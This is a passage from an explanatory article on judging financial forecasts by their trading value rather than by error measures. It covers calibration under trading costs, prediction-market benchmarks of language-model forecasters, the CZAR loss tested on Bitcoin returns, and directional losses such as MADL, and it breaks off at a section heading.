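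On the volatile day, the forecast return is normally distributed with a mean of 0.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent. A trader who cares only about average profit and pays 0.1 per cent in costs should buy, since 0.4 exceeds 0.1. The trader who gains 1 on a rise, loses 3 on a fall and pays 0.1 in costs needs a 77.5 per cent chance of a rise. The forecast chance is only 65.5 per cent, so this trader should stay out. On the calm day the chance is 78.8 per cent and both should buy. Both traders can make these decisions from the forecast distribution, so the forecaster does not need to know anything about them.

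Granger also derived simple tests for forecasts made for an asymmetric loss, using the slope of the loss function at the observed errors. For squared error, the slope averages zero when the forecast errors do. A forecast of the 25th percentile passes if a quarter of returns fall below it. Such a forecast can pass even when its errors don't average zero, so an analyst who tests only for an average error of zero would reject a forecast that suits its user.

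However, the distribution has to be accurate in the part that determines the trading decision. On the calm day, the second trader's threshold of 77.5 per cent is only just below the forecast probability. If the forecaster had put the standard deviation at 0.55 per cent instead of 0.5, the forecast probability would have been 76.6 per cent and the trader would have stayed out. The mean forecast, and therefore its MAE and RMSE, would have been the same.

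### Trading costs and overconfident forecasts

So far the cost of trading has only raised the threshold, but the threshold also depends on whether the trader already holds a position. Suppose a trader can hold anything from one unit short to one unit long and pays $c$ for each unit traded. The best plan over one period is to go fully long if the expected return is above $c$, go fully short if it is below $-c$, and otherwise keep the existing position. If $c$ is 0.05 per cent and the forecast alternates between +0.04 and -0.04 per cent, the sign strategy trades two units every period, paying 0.10 per cent to earn an expected 0.04 per cent at most. Such small changes in the forecast hardly affect RMSE, but they can make a strategy unprofitable.

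*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) includes these costs in the trading decision, along with limits such as a cap on how much the trader may buy or sell at once. It focuses on calibration, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply. A poorly calibrated forecast can cause too much trading even if its mean is accurate.

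His simplest case shows how. The trader chooses a position $w$ to maximise expected return, minus a penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}\sigma^2w^2$ for risk and a penalty $\frac{\eta}{2}(w-w_0)^2$ for moving away from the old position $w_0$. The best position is

$$w=\frac{\mu+\eta w_0}{\gamma\sigma^2+\eta}.$$

Suppose a trader starts with no position, with $\mu=0.4$ and $\gamma=1$. If the true variance is 1 and trading is free, the trader should hold 0.4 units. An overconfident forecaster who reports a variance of 0.5 leads the trader to hold 0.8 units, although the point forecast and its error are the same. With a trading cost of $\eta=1$, the two positions are 0.20 and 0.27, so the cost reduces the excess position but doesn't eliminate it.

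Ordinary calibration methods treat every part of the distribution alike. Wright instead gives more weight to the errors that most affect the trader's decision, especially when trading is expensive or a limit is close, and then adjusts the forecast probabilities to reduce the weighted errors. He argues that, under certain assumptions, the corrected forecast gives an expected trading result at least as good as the original's, even if the original has a lower MSE or MAE. However, his proof outline shows only that the correction lowers an upper bound on the error in the trader's position, which does not guarantee that the actual loss falls.

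Wright tested the method on 8,025 trading decisions in December 2025, using minute-by-minute prices of S&P 500 E-mini futures, which are contracts on the index of large US shares. He compared uncorrected forecasts with forecasts corrected by a standard calibration method and by his own. All three lost money after costs. His method had an annual Sharpe ratio of -2.29, against -3.62 without correction, and traded about 20 per cent less.

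One month is far too short to measure a Sharpe ratio. Lo's formula gives a standard error of about 3.5 for an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one month of data, so neither figure is much more than one standard error from zero. The comparison between methods is more precise, because they traded the same contract at the same times and the savings came largely from trading less. Wright's method lost 1.10 millionths less per decision than the uncorrected forecasts, with a t-statistic of about 30. But it beat standard calibration by only 0.20 millionths, so standard calibration accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement and the weighting by usefulness to the trader accounts for the rest.

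It is also unclear how often the trading limits took effect. In his main results, Wright reports that they did so in 16.0 per cent of decisions without correction and 5.1 per cent with his method, but later in the paper he gives 10.9 and 0.2 per cent. The effect of costs is clearer. Halving them raised his method's Sharpe ratio to -0.79, and doubling them lowered it to -5.29. The forecasts were identical in every case, so any measure of forecast error would have been identical too.

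### Prediction markets, where the price is the threshold

Prediction markets show the decision threshold directly. In these markets, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys a "Yes" contract at price $q$ gains $1-q$ or loses $q$, so without costs the threshold is

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)+q}=q.$$

A trader should buy "Yes" when the probability of the event is above the price and "No" when it is below.

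Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use such a market to show that a better forecast can make a worse bet. An event has a true probability of 0.6 and "Yes" costs $0.50. Forecaster A says 0.45 and forecaster B says 0.9. The usual error measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Their expected scores are

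$$\text{A: }0.6(0.45-1)^2+0.4(0.45)^2=0.2625,$$
$$\text{B: }0.6(0.9-1)^2+0.4(0.9)^2=0.33.$$

A's forecast has the smaller error, but it is below the market price of $0.50, while the true probability of "Yes" is above it. At that price, a dollar buys two contracts. A trader who follows A buys "No", which pays out 40 per cent of the time, and gets back an average of $0.80. A trader who follows B buys "Yes", which pays out 60 per cent of the time, and gets back an average of $1.20. Any forecast above 0.5 would have earned as much as B's.

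B's advantage depends on betting the same amount however confident the forecast is. Yang and colleagues also describe a cautious bettor with logarithmic utility, who splits the money between "Yes" and "No" in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Over many such bets, this bettor would lose about 2.5 per cent of their money per bet with A's forecasts and about 25 per cent with B's. For this bettor, the Brier score ranks the forecasts correctly, because B's exaggerated forecasts make the bets much too large. A bettor with the true probability of 0.6 would gain about 2 per cent per bet.

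### Error and return in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, scores large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on both measures. It gives every model the same questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, along with the same news and market prices. The published results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. For each contract, the benchmark simulates a $1 bet on the side priced lower relative to the model's forecast. The average return is the amount paid back per dollar bet, so anything below 1 is a loss. The main results cover five models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The market baseline uses the market's own prices as forecasts.

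| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score and the best return, and Llama-4-Scout had the worst of both, so smaller errors did not generally go with worse trades. Grok-4 ranked second on Brier score but fourth on return, though the intervals for the top four models' returns all overlap. Only Llama-4-Scout's return is clearly lower than GPT-5's. Because the models bet on the same events, comparing their bets directly might separate them better than these intervals do.

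The link is much weaker in the full results for 23 models, some of which are the same model at different settings. The rank correlation between Brier score and return is only about 0.15, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, the version in the table, had the best Brier score but the sixth-best return. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best return, 0.982, with a middling Brier score of 0.193. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score, 0.303, which is worse than answering 50 per cent every time. GPT-5 at another setting had the second-best Brier score, but its return of 0.890 was almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 0.884.

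Much of this disagreement may be noise. The five models with the highest returns all have confidence intervals of at least ±0.09, about twice as wide as GPT-5's, and the least precise estimates are the most likely to top a ranking by luck. The betting rule adds to the noise because a dollar buys 50 contracts at 2 cents each, so a few unlikely events can decide a model's average. Yang and colleagues also calculated a Sharpe ratio for each model's bets to allow for this variability, and GPT-5 at its highest setting ranked eleventh on that measure.

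The rule also places a bet every time. On a real exchange, fees can push the combined price of "Yes" and "No" above $1. If "Yes" costs $0.53 and "No" costs $0.51, a trader who puts the probability of "Yes" at 51 per cent expects to get back about $0.96 per dollar on either side. The best choice in Granger and Pesaran's decision is then not to bet, but Prophet Arena's rule would still place one. The average returns are therefore a poor guide to what a trader could earn by betting only when the forecast is far from the price.

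### Separate tests of forecasting and trading in 2026

The Prophet Arena results cover 2025 models. Two 2026 benchmarks each test only one side of the question. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) score AI forecasts on questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without any trading. They object to judging forecasters by profit because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Their main measure, the Alpha Score, is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price.

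On a single question, a forecaster whose probability is closer to the truth than the price is always on the right side of the price, so beating the market's expected Brier score guarantees a profitable bet on average, before costs. But a forecaster can make a profitable bet without beating it. In the example from Yang and colleagues, a market price of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so A and B both have negative Alpha Scores, at -0.0125 and -0.08, yet B still makes money. The guarantee also does not hold when an analyst averages over many questions, since a large improvement on one can outweigh small mistakes on the wrong side of the price on many others.

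Accuracy also takes a long time to measure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true Alpha Score of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved predictions, and that detecting 0.01 requires about four times as many. On the same scaling, detecting GPT-5's lead of 0.003 over the market in Prophet Arena would take more than 15,000. Their scores for different kinds of AI forecaster come from a simulation, so they do not measure how current models perform.

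Prediction Arena, the other 2026 benchmark, gave six leading language models real money to trade for 57 days. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that all six lost between 16 and 30.8 per cent on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1 per cent. They attribute the difference to influences on profit other than forecasting skill.

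## Short-horizon Bitcoin returns: why a forecast of zero scores so well

A forecast of zero return in every period is useless to a trader because it never predicts a rise or a fall. But it is hard to beat on MAE or RMSE over short periods, because the average return over 15 minutes or an hour is tiny compared with the usual price move. A model that gets the direction right more than half the time can easily have larger errors than the zero forecast.

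In *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a model must predict the direction correctly to beat the zero forecast. They then designed a loss function that lowers this threshold and tested it on Bitcoin. The problem had come up on Allora, a network that combines forecasts from competing models and uses their losses to set their rewards. Allora's developers report in a forum post, *CZAR loss function for returns prediction topics*, that the network often gave too much weight to constant forecasts near the mean return.

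### How often a forecast must be right to beat zero

Measure returns in units of their standard deviation, so that the return $r$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Pfeffer and colleagues describe a model's forecasts as

$$f=\rho r+s\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, independent of the return. The signal coefficient $\rho$ measures how strongly the forecast follows the return, and the noise scale $s$ measures how much it moves for no reason. The forecast error is $(\rho-1)r+s\varepsilon$. Its two parts are independent, so their variances add:

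$$\text{MSE}=(1-\rho)^2+s^2.$$

The zero forecast has $\rho=0$ and $s=0$, so its MSE is 1. A forecast with $\rho=0.1$ and $s=0.5$ has an MSE of $0.81+0.25=1.06$, which is an out-of-sample R-squared of -6 per cent against the zero forecast.

That second forecast is still right about direction 56 per cent of the time. The forecast has the wrong sign only when the point $(r,\varepsilon)$ falls between the lines $r=0$ and $\rho r+s\varepsilon=0$. A pair of independent standard normal variables is equally likely to point in any direction, and the two lines meet at an angle of $\arctan(s/\rho)$, so the forecast is wrong a share $\arctan(s/\rho)/\pi$ of the time. Directional accuracy is the rest:

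$$\text{DA}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\rho}{s}.$$

To break even with the zero forecast, a model needs $(1-\rho)^2+s^2=1$, so the smallest sufficient signal is $\rho=1-\sqrt{1-s^2}$. Putting this into the formula for directional accuracy gives an expression that simplifies to

$$\text{DA}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin s}{2\pi}.$$

| Noise scale $s$ | Signal needed | Directional accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
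| 0.1 | 0.005 | 51.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 54.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 58.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 64.8% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 75.0% |

If the noise scale is above 1, no forecast of this kind can beat zero.

These hurdles are very high for short-term trading. In this model, someone who predicts the direction of hourly returns correctly only 51.3 per cent of the time would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3 before costs, because the small advantage recurs 8,766 times a year. Yet the same forecaster would have a higher MSE than the zero forecast if the noise scale exceeded about 0.08.

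Using MAE instead makes no difference. The error is normally distributed with a mean of zero, so its MAE is always $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its RMSE. Pfeffer and colleagues prove that the break-even curve is the same for every symmetric loss that rises with the size of the error, whether an analyst averages the losses or their logarithms.

### The same forecasts after rescaling

The break-even curve applies to the model's raw forecasts. An analyst could first multiply them all by a positive constant without changing any trade. The following derivation uses the model from Pfeffer and colleagues' paper but does not appear there.

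Multiplying the forecast by $b$ gives

$$\text{MSE}(b)=1-2b\rho+b^2(\rho^2+s^2).$$

This is smallest at $b=\rho/(\rho^2+s^2)$, the slope from a regression of returns on forecasts. Writing $R$ for the correlation between forecast and return, which here is $\rho/\sqrt{\rho^2+s^2}$, the smallest MSE is

$$1-\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+s^2}=1-R^2.$$

Directional accuracy in the same model is $\frac12+\arcsin(R)/\pi$. As $R$ rises from 0 to 1, directional accuracy rises and the rescaled MSE falls. Both measures therefore rank forecasts with a positive $R$ in the same order, and any such forecast, once rescaled, has a lower MSE than a forecast of zero.

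| Forecast | $\rho$ | $s$ | MSE | Directional accuracy | Best slope | MSE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | none | none | 1.00 |
| Small | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 53.2% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 56.3% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Very noisy | 0.3 | 1 | 1.49 | 59.3% | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Before rescaling, MSE ranks the three skilled forecasts in the opposite order to directional accuracy and places two of them below a forecast of zero. Rescaling reverses the MSE ranking without changing any trades. In this model, as with forecaster B in the four-return example, the poor ranking comes from the uncorrected scale of the forecasts rather than from squared error itself.

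Real forecasts are harder to rescale because the analyst has to estimate the slope. With 2,000 observations, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.022. If the true correlation is 0.02, the estimated slope will have the wrong sign nearly a fifth of the time, and rescaling by that slope would reverse every trade. Real returns also have fat tails and changing volatility, so the exact link between correlation and directional accuracy no longer holds.

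### When small forecasts are the right size

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, show why forecasts close to zero can be correct, although researchers often treat them as a sign that training has gone wrong. After the rescaling that minimises squared error, a forecast's standard deviation, as a fraction of the returns' standard deviation, equals its absolute correlation with the returns. A forecast with a correlation of 0.05 should therefore vary only 5 per cent as much as the returns do, and any more variation would increase the squared error.

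Their experiments support this explanation. They forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US shares, and the predictions were nearly flat. When they forecast trading volume for the same shares in the same way, the flatness largely disappeared, because volume is much easier to predict. They also show that if returns are symmetrically distributed around their conditional mean, training on absolute error leads to the same small forecasts as training on squared error.

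Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, points out that when there is nothing to predict, zero is the best possible forecast under squared loss, and that a more flexible model only adds random movements around it. On high-frequency euro-dollar exchange rate data, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, had larger errors than a simple linear model in a large majority of forecasting windows.

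A model that ranks behind the zero forecast may therefore lack skill, in which case the ranking is right, or it may have skill but produce forecasts that are too large in magnitude. MSE alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the correlation between forecasts and returns can.

### How the CZAR loss works

Pfeffer and colleagues changed the loss instead of rescaling the forecasts. CZAR stands for Composite Zero-Agnostic Return. It starts by dividing the return and the forecast by the recent standard deviation of returns, giving $z$ and $\hat z$. Let $\Delta=|\hat z-z|$ be the size of the error, and let

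$$d=\frac{1}{1+\beta|z|}$$

be a discount that starts at 1 when the price does not move and shrinks as the move gets larger. The loss has two branches:

$$L=\begin{cases}(1-d)\,\Delta+\dfrac{\alpha}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if the forecast is too small or has the wrong sign,}\\[2mm] d\,\dfrac{\alpha}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if it has the right sign but is too large.}\end{cases}$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the squared penalty, and a fitted formula then gives $\beta$, which is 31.2 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.32 for $\alpha=0.01$. The losses below are for a return two standard deviations above zero.

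| Forecast | Squared error | CZAR, $\alpha=0.01$ | CZAR, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 9 | 1.22 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.97 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| +3 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| +4 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

If the actual return is +2, squared error penalizes forecasts of +1 and +3 equally. CZAR barely penalizes predicting too large a rise, but heavily penalizes predicting a fall or too small a rise. This heavier penalty is nearly proportional to the error when $\alpha=0.01$, but with $\alpha=1$ the squared term dominates for large errors. When the actual return is zero, neither direction is correct and the loss becomes ordinary squared error.

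Unlike the linlin and LINEX losses, CZAR changes sides with the return, so it does not push every forecast in one direction.

#### The floor used in evaluation

Pfeffer and colleagues compare models by the average logarithm of their losses, which stops a few very large losses from dominating. However, the logarithm of a very small loss is a large negative number, which helps the zero forecast whenever the price barely moves. Suppose the returns in two periods are 0.01 and 2. The zero forecast misses by 0.01 and 2, while forecasts of 0.5 and 2.5 miss by 0.49 and 0.5. The second pair has less than half the average absolute error and gets the direction right both times. The zero forecast still has the lower average logarithm, because the geometric mean of its errors is 0.14, against 0.49.

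CZAR therefore adds a floor to the loss when the return is small. With $\alpha=1$, the floor is 2.19 when the price does not move, 0.79 when it moves by one standard deviation and 0.03 when it moves by two. The floor depends only on the return, so it is the same for every forecaster. It matters only when an analyst averages the logarithms of the losses, and has no effect on training or on a ranking by ordinary average loss.

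With this floor, the accuracy needed to beat a forecast of zero stays within about 5 percentage points of 50 per cent in the Gaussian model, even at a noise scale of 1.5. Fat-tailed returns raise the required accuracy, but it remains well below the accuracy needed under MSE. This result is partly by design, because Pfeffer and colleagues used the Gaussian model to choose $\beta$ and the floor.

A lower hurdle also has a drawback for traders who pay transaction costs. In its forum post, Allora aimed to treat the zero forecast as equal to random draws from the distribution of returns. Neither has any skill, but a trader who followed the random draws would keep paying to switch between long and short positions, while the zero forecast generates no trades.

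#### Does CZAR remove the pull towards zero?

Training with CZAR can still favor a forecast of zero, although Pfeffer and colleagues write that CZAR removes the attraction of that forecast by construction. The training loss is convex in the forecast and does not change when the forecast and the return both switch sign. If returns are symmetrically distributed around zero, a forecast of zero therefore minimizes the expected loss.

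CZAR enlarges forecasts when the expected return is not zero. If the next return is normal with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations, the best forecast under squared error is 0.05. Under CZAR it is about 0.07 with $\alpha=1$ and about 0.36 with $\alpha=0.01$. All three forecasts have the same sign and lead to the same trade. For a model that predicts symmetric returns as well as possible, CZAR therefore changes only the scale of the forecasts, so any trading gain must come from its effect on imperfect models.

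Skewed returns are different. In the Skouras example where absolute error led the trader to sell short and lose money, CZAR gives a positive forecast for either value of $\alpha$, so the trader would buy.

### The Bitcoin experiment

Pfeffer and colleagues tested the loss on real prices by training LightGBM models to predict Bitcoin's return over the next 15 minutes and the next hour. LightGBM forecasts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The inputs were recent returns and volatility, the shape of recent price moves, trading volume, and the time of day and week.

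At each horizon they used 20,000 intervals for training and held back the last 2,000 of these to choose hyperparameters. They then skipped one interval and tested on the next 2,000. Each model had 300 tuning trials, and each trial stopped adding trees after 100 rounds without an improvement on the held-back data. The selection loss was the average logarithm of the model's own training loss. They adjusted the learning rate for each loss so that differences in scale between the losses would not make some models take much larger steps than others.

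They compared absolute error and squared error with six fixed values of $\alpha$ and a version in which the tuning procedure chose $\alpha$. The table shows five of the nine models at each horizon. "Large moves" are returns of more than one standard deviation, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns. The Sharpe ratios come from the sign strategy and exclude trading costs.

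| Training loss | Direction right | Right on large moves | Spread | Correlation | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | | | | | |
| Absolute error | 51.0% | 47.3% | 12% | 0.019 | -4.97 |
| Squared error | 51.4% | 49.9% | 7% | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| CZAR, $\alpha=0.01$ | 52.2% | 50.1% | 36% | 0.017 | -0.95 |
| CZAR, $\alpha=1$ | 51.4% | 52.7% | 15% | 0.055 | 5.08 |
| CZAR, tuned | 52.4% | 56.1% | 25% | 0.039 | 7.09 |
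| **One hour** | | | | | |
| Absolute error | 51.8% | 47.3% | 11% | 0.019 | -1.09 |
| Squared error | 51.7% | 48.5% | 10% | 0.001 | 1.29 |
| CZAR, $\alpha=0.01$ | 52.6% | 52.4% | 29% | 0.034 | 2.38 |
| CZAR, $\alpha=1$ | 51.2% | 52.9% | 24% | 0.041 | 3.21 |
| CZAR, tuned | 51.9% | 52.0% | 35% | 0.031 | 3.00 |

Overall directional accuracy barely differed among the 18 models, ranging from 51.0 to 53.1 per cent with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. On large moves, the models trained on absolute or squared error were right half the time or less, while every CZAR model was right more than half the time. The 15-minute model trained on absolute error was right 51.0 per cent of the time overall but still lost money, because it did worse on the large moves, which affect profit most.

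#### Were the forecasts too small?

By the rule from Wan and colleagues, the models trained on absolute and squared error had not shrunk their forecasts far enough towards zero, although Pfeffer and colleagues describe them as having shrunk too far. The forecasts of the 15-minute model trained on squared error had a correlation of 0.016 with returns, so their spread should have been 1.6 per cent of the spread of returns, but it was 7 per cent.

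The same two columns give each model's approximate MSE. If $a$ is the spread and $R$ the correlation, the MSE divided by the variance of returns is $1-2aR+a^2$, ignoring any constant bias. By this calculation, all 18 models had a higher MSE than the zero forecast. At 15 minutes, the excess ranged from 0.2 per cent for the model trained on squared error to 12 per cent for CZAR with $\alpha=0.01$.

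Across the nine 15-minute models, this MSE had almost no rank correlation with the Sharpe ratio. After rescaling, MSE ranks models by their correlation with returns, and that ranking had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the Sharpe ratio. Much of the disagreement between MSE and profit therefore came from the scale of the forecasts. The close agreement after rescaling is partly due to measuring correlation and the Sharpe ratio on the same returns, as with Acar's hit rates, so it does not show that correlation would pick the most profitable model for the following month.

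#### How reliable are the trading results?

The 15-minute test lasted about 21 days and the hourly test about 83. By Lo's approximation, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.2 for the 15-minute test and 2.1 for the hourly test. Even the best result, a Sharpe ratio of 7.09 in the 15-minute test, is only 1.7 standard errors above zero. It is 6.1 higher than the squared-error model's ratio, but that difference would reach two standard errors only if the two strategies' returns had a correlation above about 0.73. Pfeffer and colleagues do not report the correlation. In the hourly test, the tuned CZAR model's Sharpe ratio was only 1.7 higher than the squared-error model's.

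The results for different values of $\alpha$ also look noisy. At 15 minutes, the Sharpe ratio was 5.62 with $\alpha=0.005$, -0.95 with $\alpha=0.01$ and 3.95 with $\alpha=0.05$, although nothing in the loss changes abruptly between these values.

Agreement between the two horizons is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test periods overlap. Both tests use the most recent data, so the 21-day period falls within the 83-day one, and the same large moves in Bitcoin's price can affect both. The accuracy on large moves is somewhat better evidence, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But 56.1 per cent is the highest of seven CZAR results at that horizon, and the tuned model did not repeat it at one hour.

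Trading costs could easily remove the profit. A Sharpe ratio of 7.09 at 15 minutes means earning about 3.8 per cent of a standard deviation per interval. If the standard deviation is 0.2 per cent and the forecast changes sign in half of the intervals, the trader trades one unit per interval on average. A cost of 0.008 per cent per unit would then use up the whole gain.

### Training on CZAR but selecting on absolute error

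Pfeffer and colleagues then repeated the 15-minute experiment with the same training losses, but used the average logarithm of the absolute error on the held-back data to choose each model's hyperparameters and decide when to stop adding trees. The CZAR models still used CZAR as their loss during training.

The CZAR models' forecasts shrank back towards zero. Their spread fell from roughly 16–40 per cent of the spread of returns to 4–10 per cent, and their accuracy on large moves fell to about 50 per cent. An analyst who had replaced the training loss would have ended up with much the same kind of model as one who had not.

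For example, LightGBM starts from a constant forecast, and its forecasts spread out as it adds trees. Suppose their correlation with returns stays at 0.04. The relative MSE is then $1-0.08a+a^2$, where $a$ is the spread. It falls from 1 to 0.9984 as the spread grows to 4 per cent, returns to 1 at 8 per cent and reaches 1.0425 at 25 per cent. Selecting by squared error would therefore keep the model with a spread of 4 per cent. In the Gaussian model, the average logarithm of absolute error gives the same ranking and so the same stopping point. Training on CZAR may make the forecasts spread out faster, but the selection rule discards the later trees.

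If the correlation stayed the same, stopping early would not matter to a trader who uses only the sign. It does harm when the later trees raise the correlation as well as the spread. Suppose an early version of the model has a spread of 3 per cent and a correlation of 0.03, while a later version has a spread of 25 per cent and a correlation of 0.06. Their relative MSEs are 0.999 and 1.033, so selection on MSE keeps the early version. In the Gaussian model, the sign strategy's average profit is proportional to the correlation, so the discarded version would have earned twice as much on average. After rescaling, the MSEs are 0.9991 and 0.9964, so selection on MSE would keep the later version.

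The fall in accuracy on large moves suggests that the check discarded some useful models in this way, since shrinking every forecast in proportion would have left the signs unchanged. The fall could also be due to chance. The original accuracies ranged from 50.1 to 56.1 per cent with a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the best ones would probably have fallen in any repetition. The shrinkage is much clearer than the loss of accuracy because it was large and affected all the CZAR models. Pfeffer and colleagues ran the check only at 15 minutes and give no Sharpe ratios for it.

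#### The missing comparison

They conclude that training with CZAR is necessary but not sufficient. The check supports "not sufficient", but the 15-minute results show that one more experiment is needed to establish that CZAR training is necessary.

| | Selected on log absolute error | Selected on CZAR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on absolute or squared error | Spread 7-12%, large moves 47-50% | Not reported |
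| Trained on CZAR | Spread 4-10%, large moves about 50% | Spread 15-36%, large moves 50-56% |

The logarithm of a squared error is twice the logarithm of the absolute error, so the models trained on squared error and on absolute error were selected by the same rule, and both belong in the left-hand column. Among models selected by that rule, the training loss made little difference. If models trained on squared error also did better when selected on CZAR, most of the benefit would come from selection, and analysts could keep training models as they do now.

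The check also doesn't show how far ordinary MAE would have shrunk the models' forecasts. Averaging logarithms heavily rewards errors very close to zero, which the zero forecast makes whenever Bitcoin barely moves. Short-term returns also cluster around zero more than a normal distribution does. Plain MAE has no such reward, so it might have shrunk the forecasts less. But plain MAE and MSE still penalise exaggerated forecasts, and the example with a correlation of 0.04 applies directly to MSE.

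Instead of replacing the selection loss with CZAR, an analyst could keep squared error and rescale each candidate model's forecasts before comparing them. The analyst would estimate the slope for rescaling on one part of the held-back data and the MSE on another. Another option is MADL, the negative of the sign strategy's average return, which ignores the size of the forecasts. Pfeffer and colleagues tested neither approach. Whatever the criterion, 2,000 held-back returns are few for choosing among 300 trials, because the standard error of a correlation, 0.022, is about as large as many of the correlations in their results.

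### Shrinkage in models that adapt during use

Forecasts can also shrink after a model is put into use. In test-time adaptation, the original model stays fixed while a small added module keeps learning from new outcomes. *DPAL* (Lian, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives an example using Apple's daily share returns. When the module learned by reducing MSE, the adapted forecasts stayed within a narrow range of small positive values, while the actual returns kept changing sign. A trader applying the sign strategy to these forecasts would have held the share throughout.

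Lian and colleagues add two terms to the MSE. One compares the price path implied by the forecasts with the actual path, so that small errors in the same direction do not build up over many days. The other is meant to improve direction:

$$L_{\text{dir}}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max(0,-f_tr_t).$$

The directional penalty is zero when forecast and return have the same sign, and the product of their sizes when the signs differ. A forecast of zero therefore never incurs it. For a positive forecast $f$, the expected penalty is $f$ times the average of $\max(0,-r)$, which is positive whenever the price can fall. For a negative forecast, the expected penalty is positive whenever the price can rise. If the return could go either way, the expected penalty is smallest at a forecast of zero, so the directional term adds to the shrinkage.

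Lian and colleagues multiply the directional term by 100,000 because it uses raw returns while the MSE uses standardised ones. At this weight, the pull towards zero can be very strong. If daily returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a forecast of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of a standard deviation, has an expected directional penalty of about 1.6 after weighting. The MSE of the zero forecast is only 1, and a well-scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it by just 0.01. CZAR has the opposite effect here, because any nonzero return pushes the forecast away from zero and towards the actual return.

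Lian and colleagues tested the loss on eight sets of financial series, most of them US shares, with five forecasting models and two adaptation methods. It reduced the error of the implied price paths in most cases. It also reduced the MSE or MAE of the standardised returns in 470 of 480 comparisons with the original adaptation losses, as one would expect if it pulled noisy forecasts towards zero. The researchers did not include a zero forecast in the comparison. They also report no directional accuracy or trading results, so it is unclear whether the adapted models became any better at predicting which way prices would move.

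## Bitcoin and crude oil: hyperparameters chosen by MAE and by a directional loss

An analyst who trades on the sign of a forecast can choose a model by its profit on held-out data instead of its forecast error. Mean Absolute Directional Loss (MADL) is a loss function for this purpose. Michańków, Sakowski and Ślepaczuk (2023), in *Mean Absolute Directional Loss as a New Loss Function*, compared it with MAE on daily prices of Bitcoin and crude oil. They varied the loss for choosing hyperparameters separately from the loss for training. This matters because selecting on absolute error can undo the effect of changing the training loss, as happened in the CZAR experiment.

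Their model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Adjustable gates control how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds.

### What MADL measures

For forecasts $f_t$ and returns $r_t$ over $n$ periods,

$$\text{MADL}=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{sign}(f_tr_t)\,|r_t|.$$

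A period lowers the loss by the size of the return if the forecast had the right sign, and raises it by the same amount if it had the wrong one. Since $\text{sign}(f_tr_t)\,|r_t|$ equals $\text{sign}(f_t)\,r_t$, this is

$$\text{MADL}=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{sign}(f_t)\,r_t,$$

which is minus the average return of the sign strategy before costs.

In the four-return example, forecaster A has a MADL of +2 and forecaster B a MADL of -2, so B ranks higher by MADL, though not by MAE or RMSE. Halving or doubling B's forecasts doesn't change its score. MADL also ranks the forecasts for Skouras's skewed asset correctly, with a score of +1.92 for the median forecast and -1.92 for the mean.

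MADL ignores a forecast's size, so one of +0.001 per cent scores the same as one of +3 per cent. A model with a good MADL can therefore be useless to a trader who buys only when the forecast exceeds the trading cost, or who stakes more on larger forecasts.

MADL is also as noisy as any other trading result. If 100 settings had no skill and unrelated returns, the best one over four years of data would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.25 on average.

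### A loss with no slope

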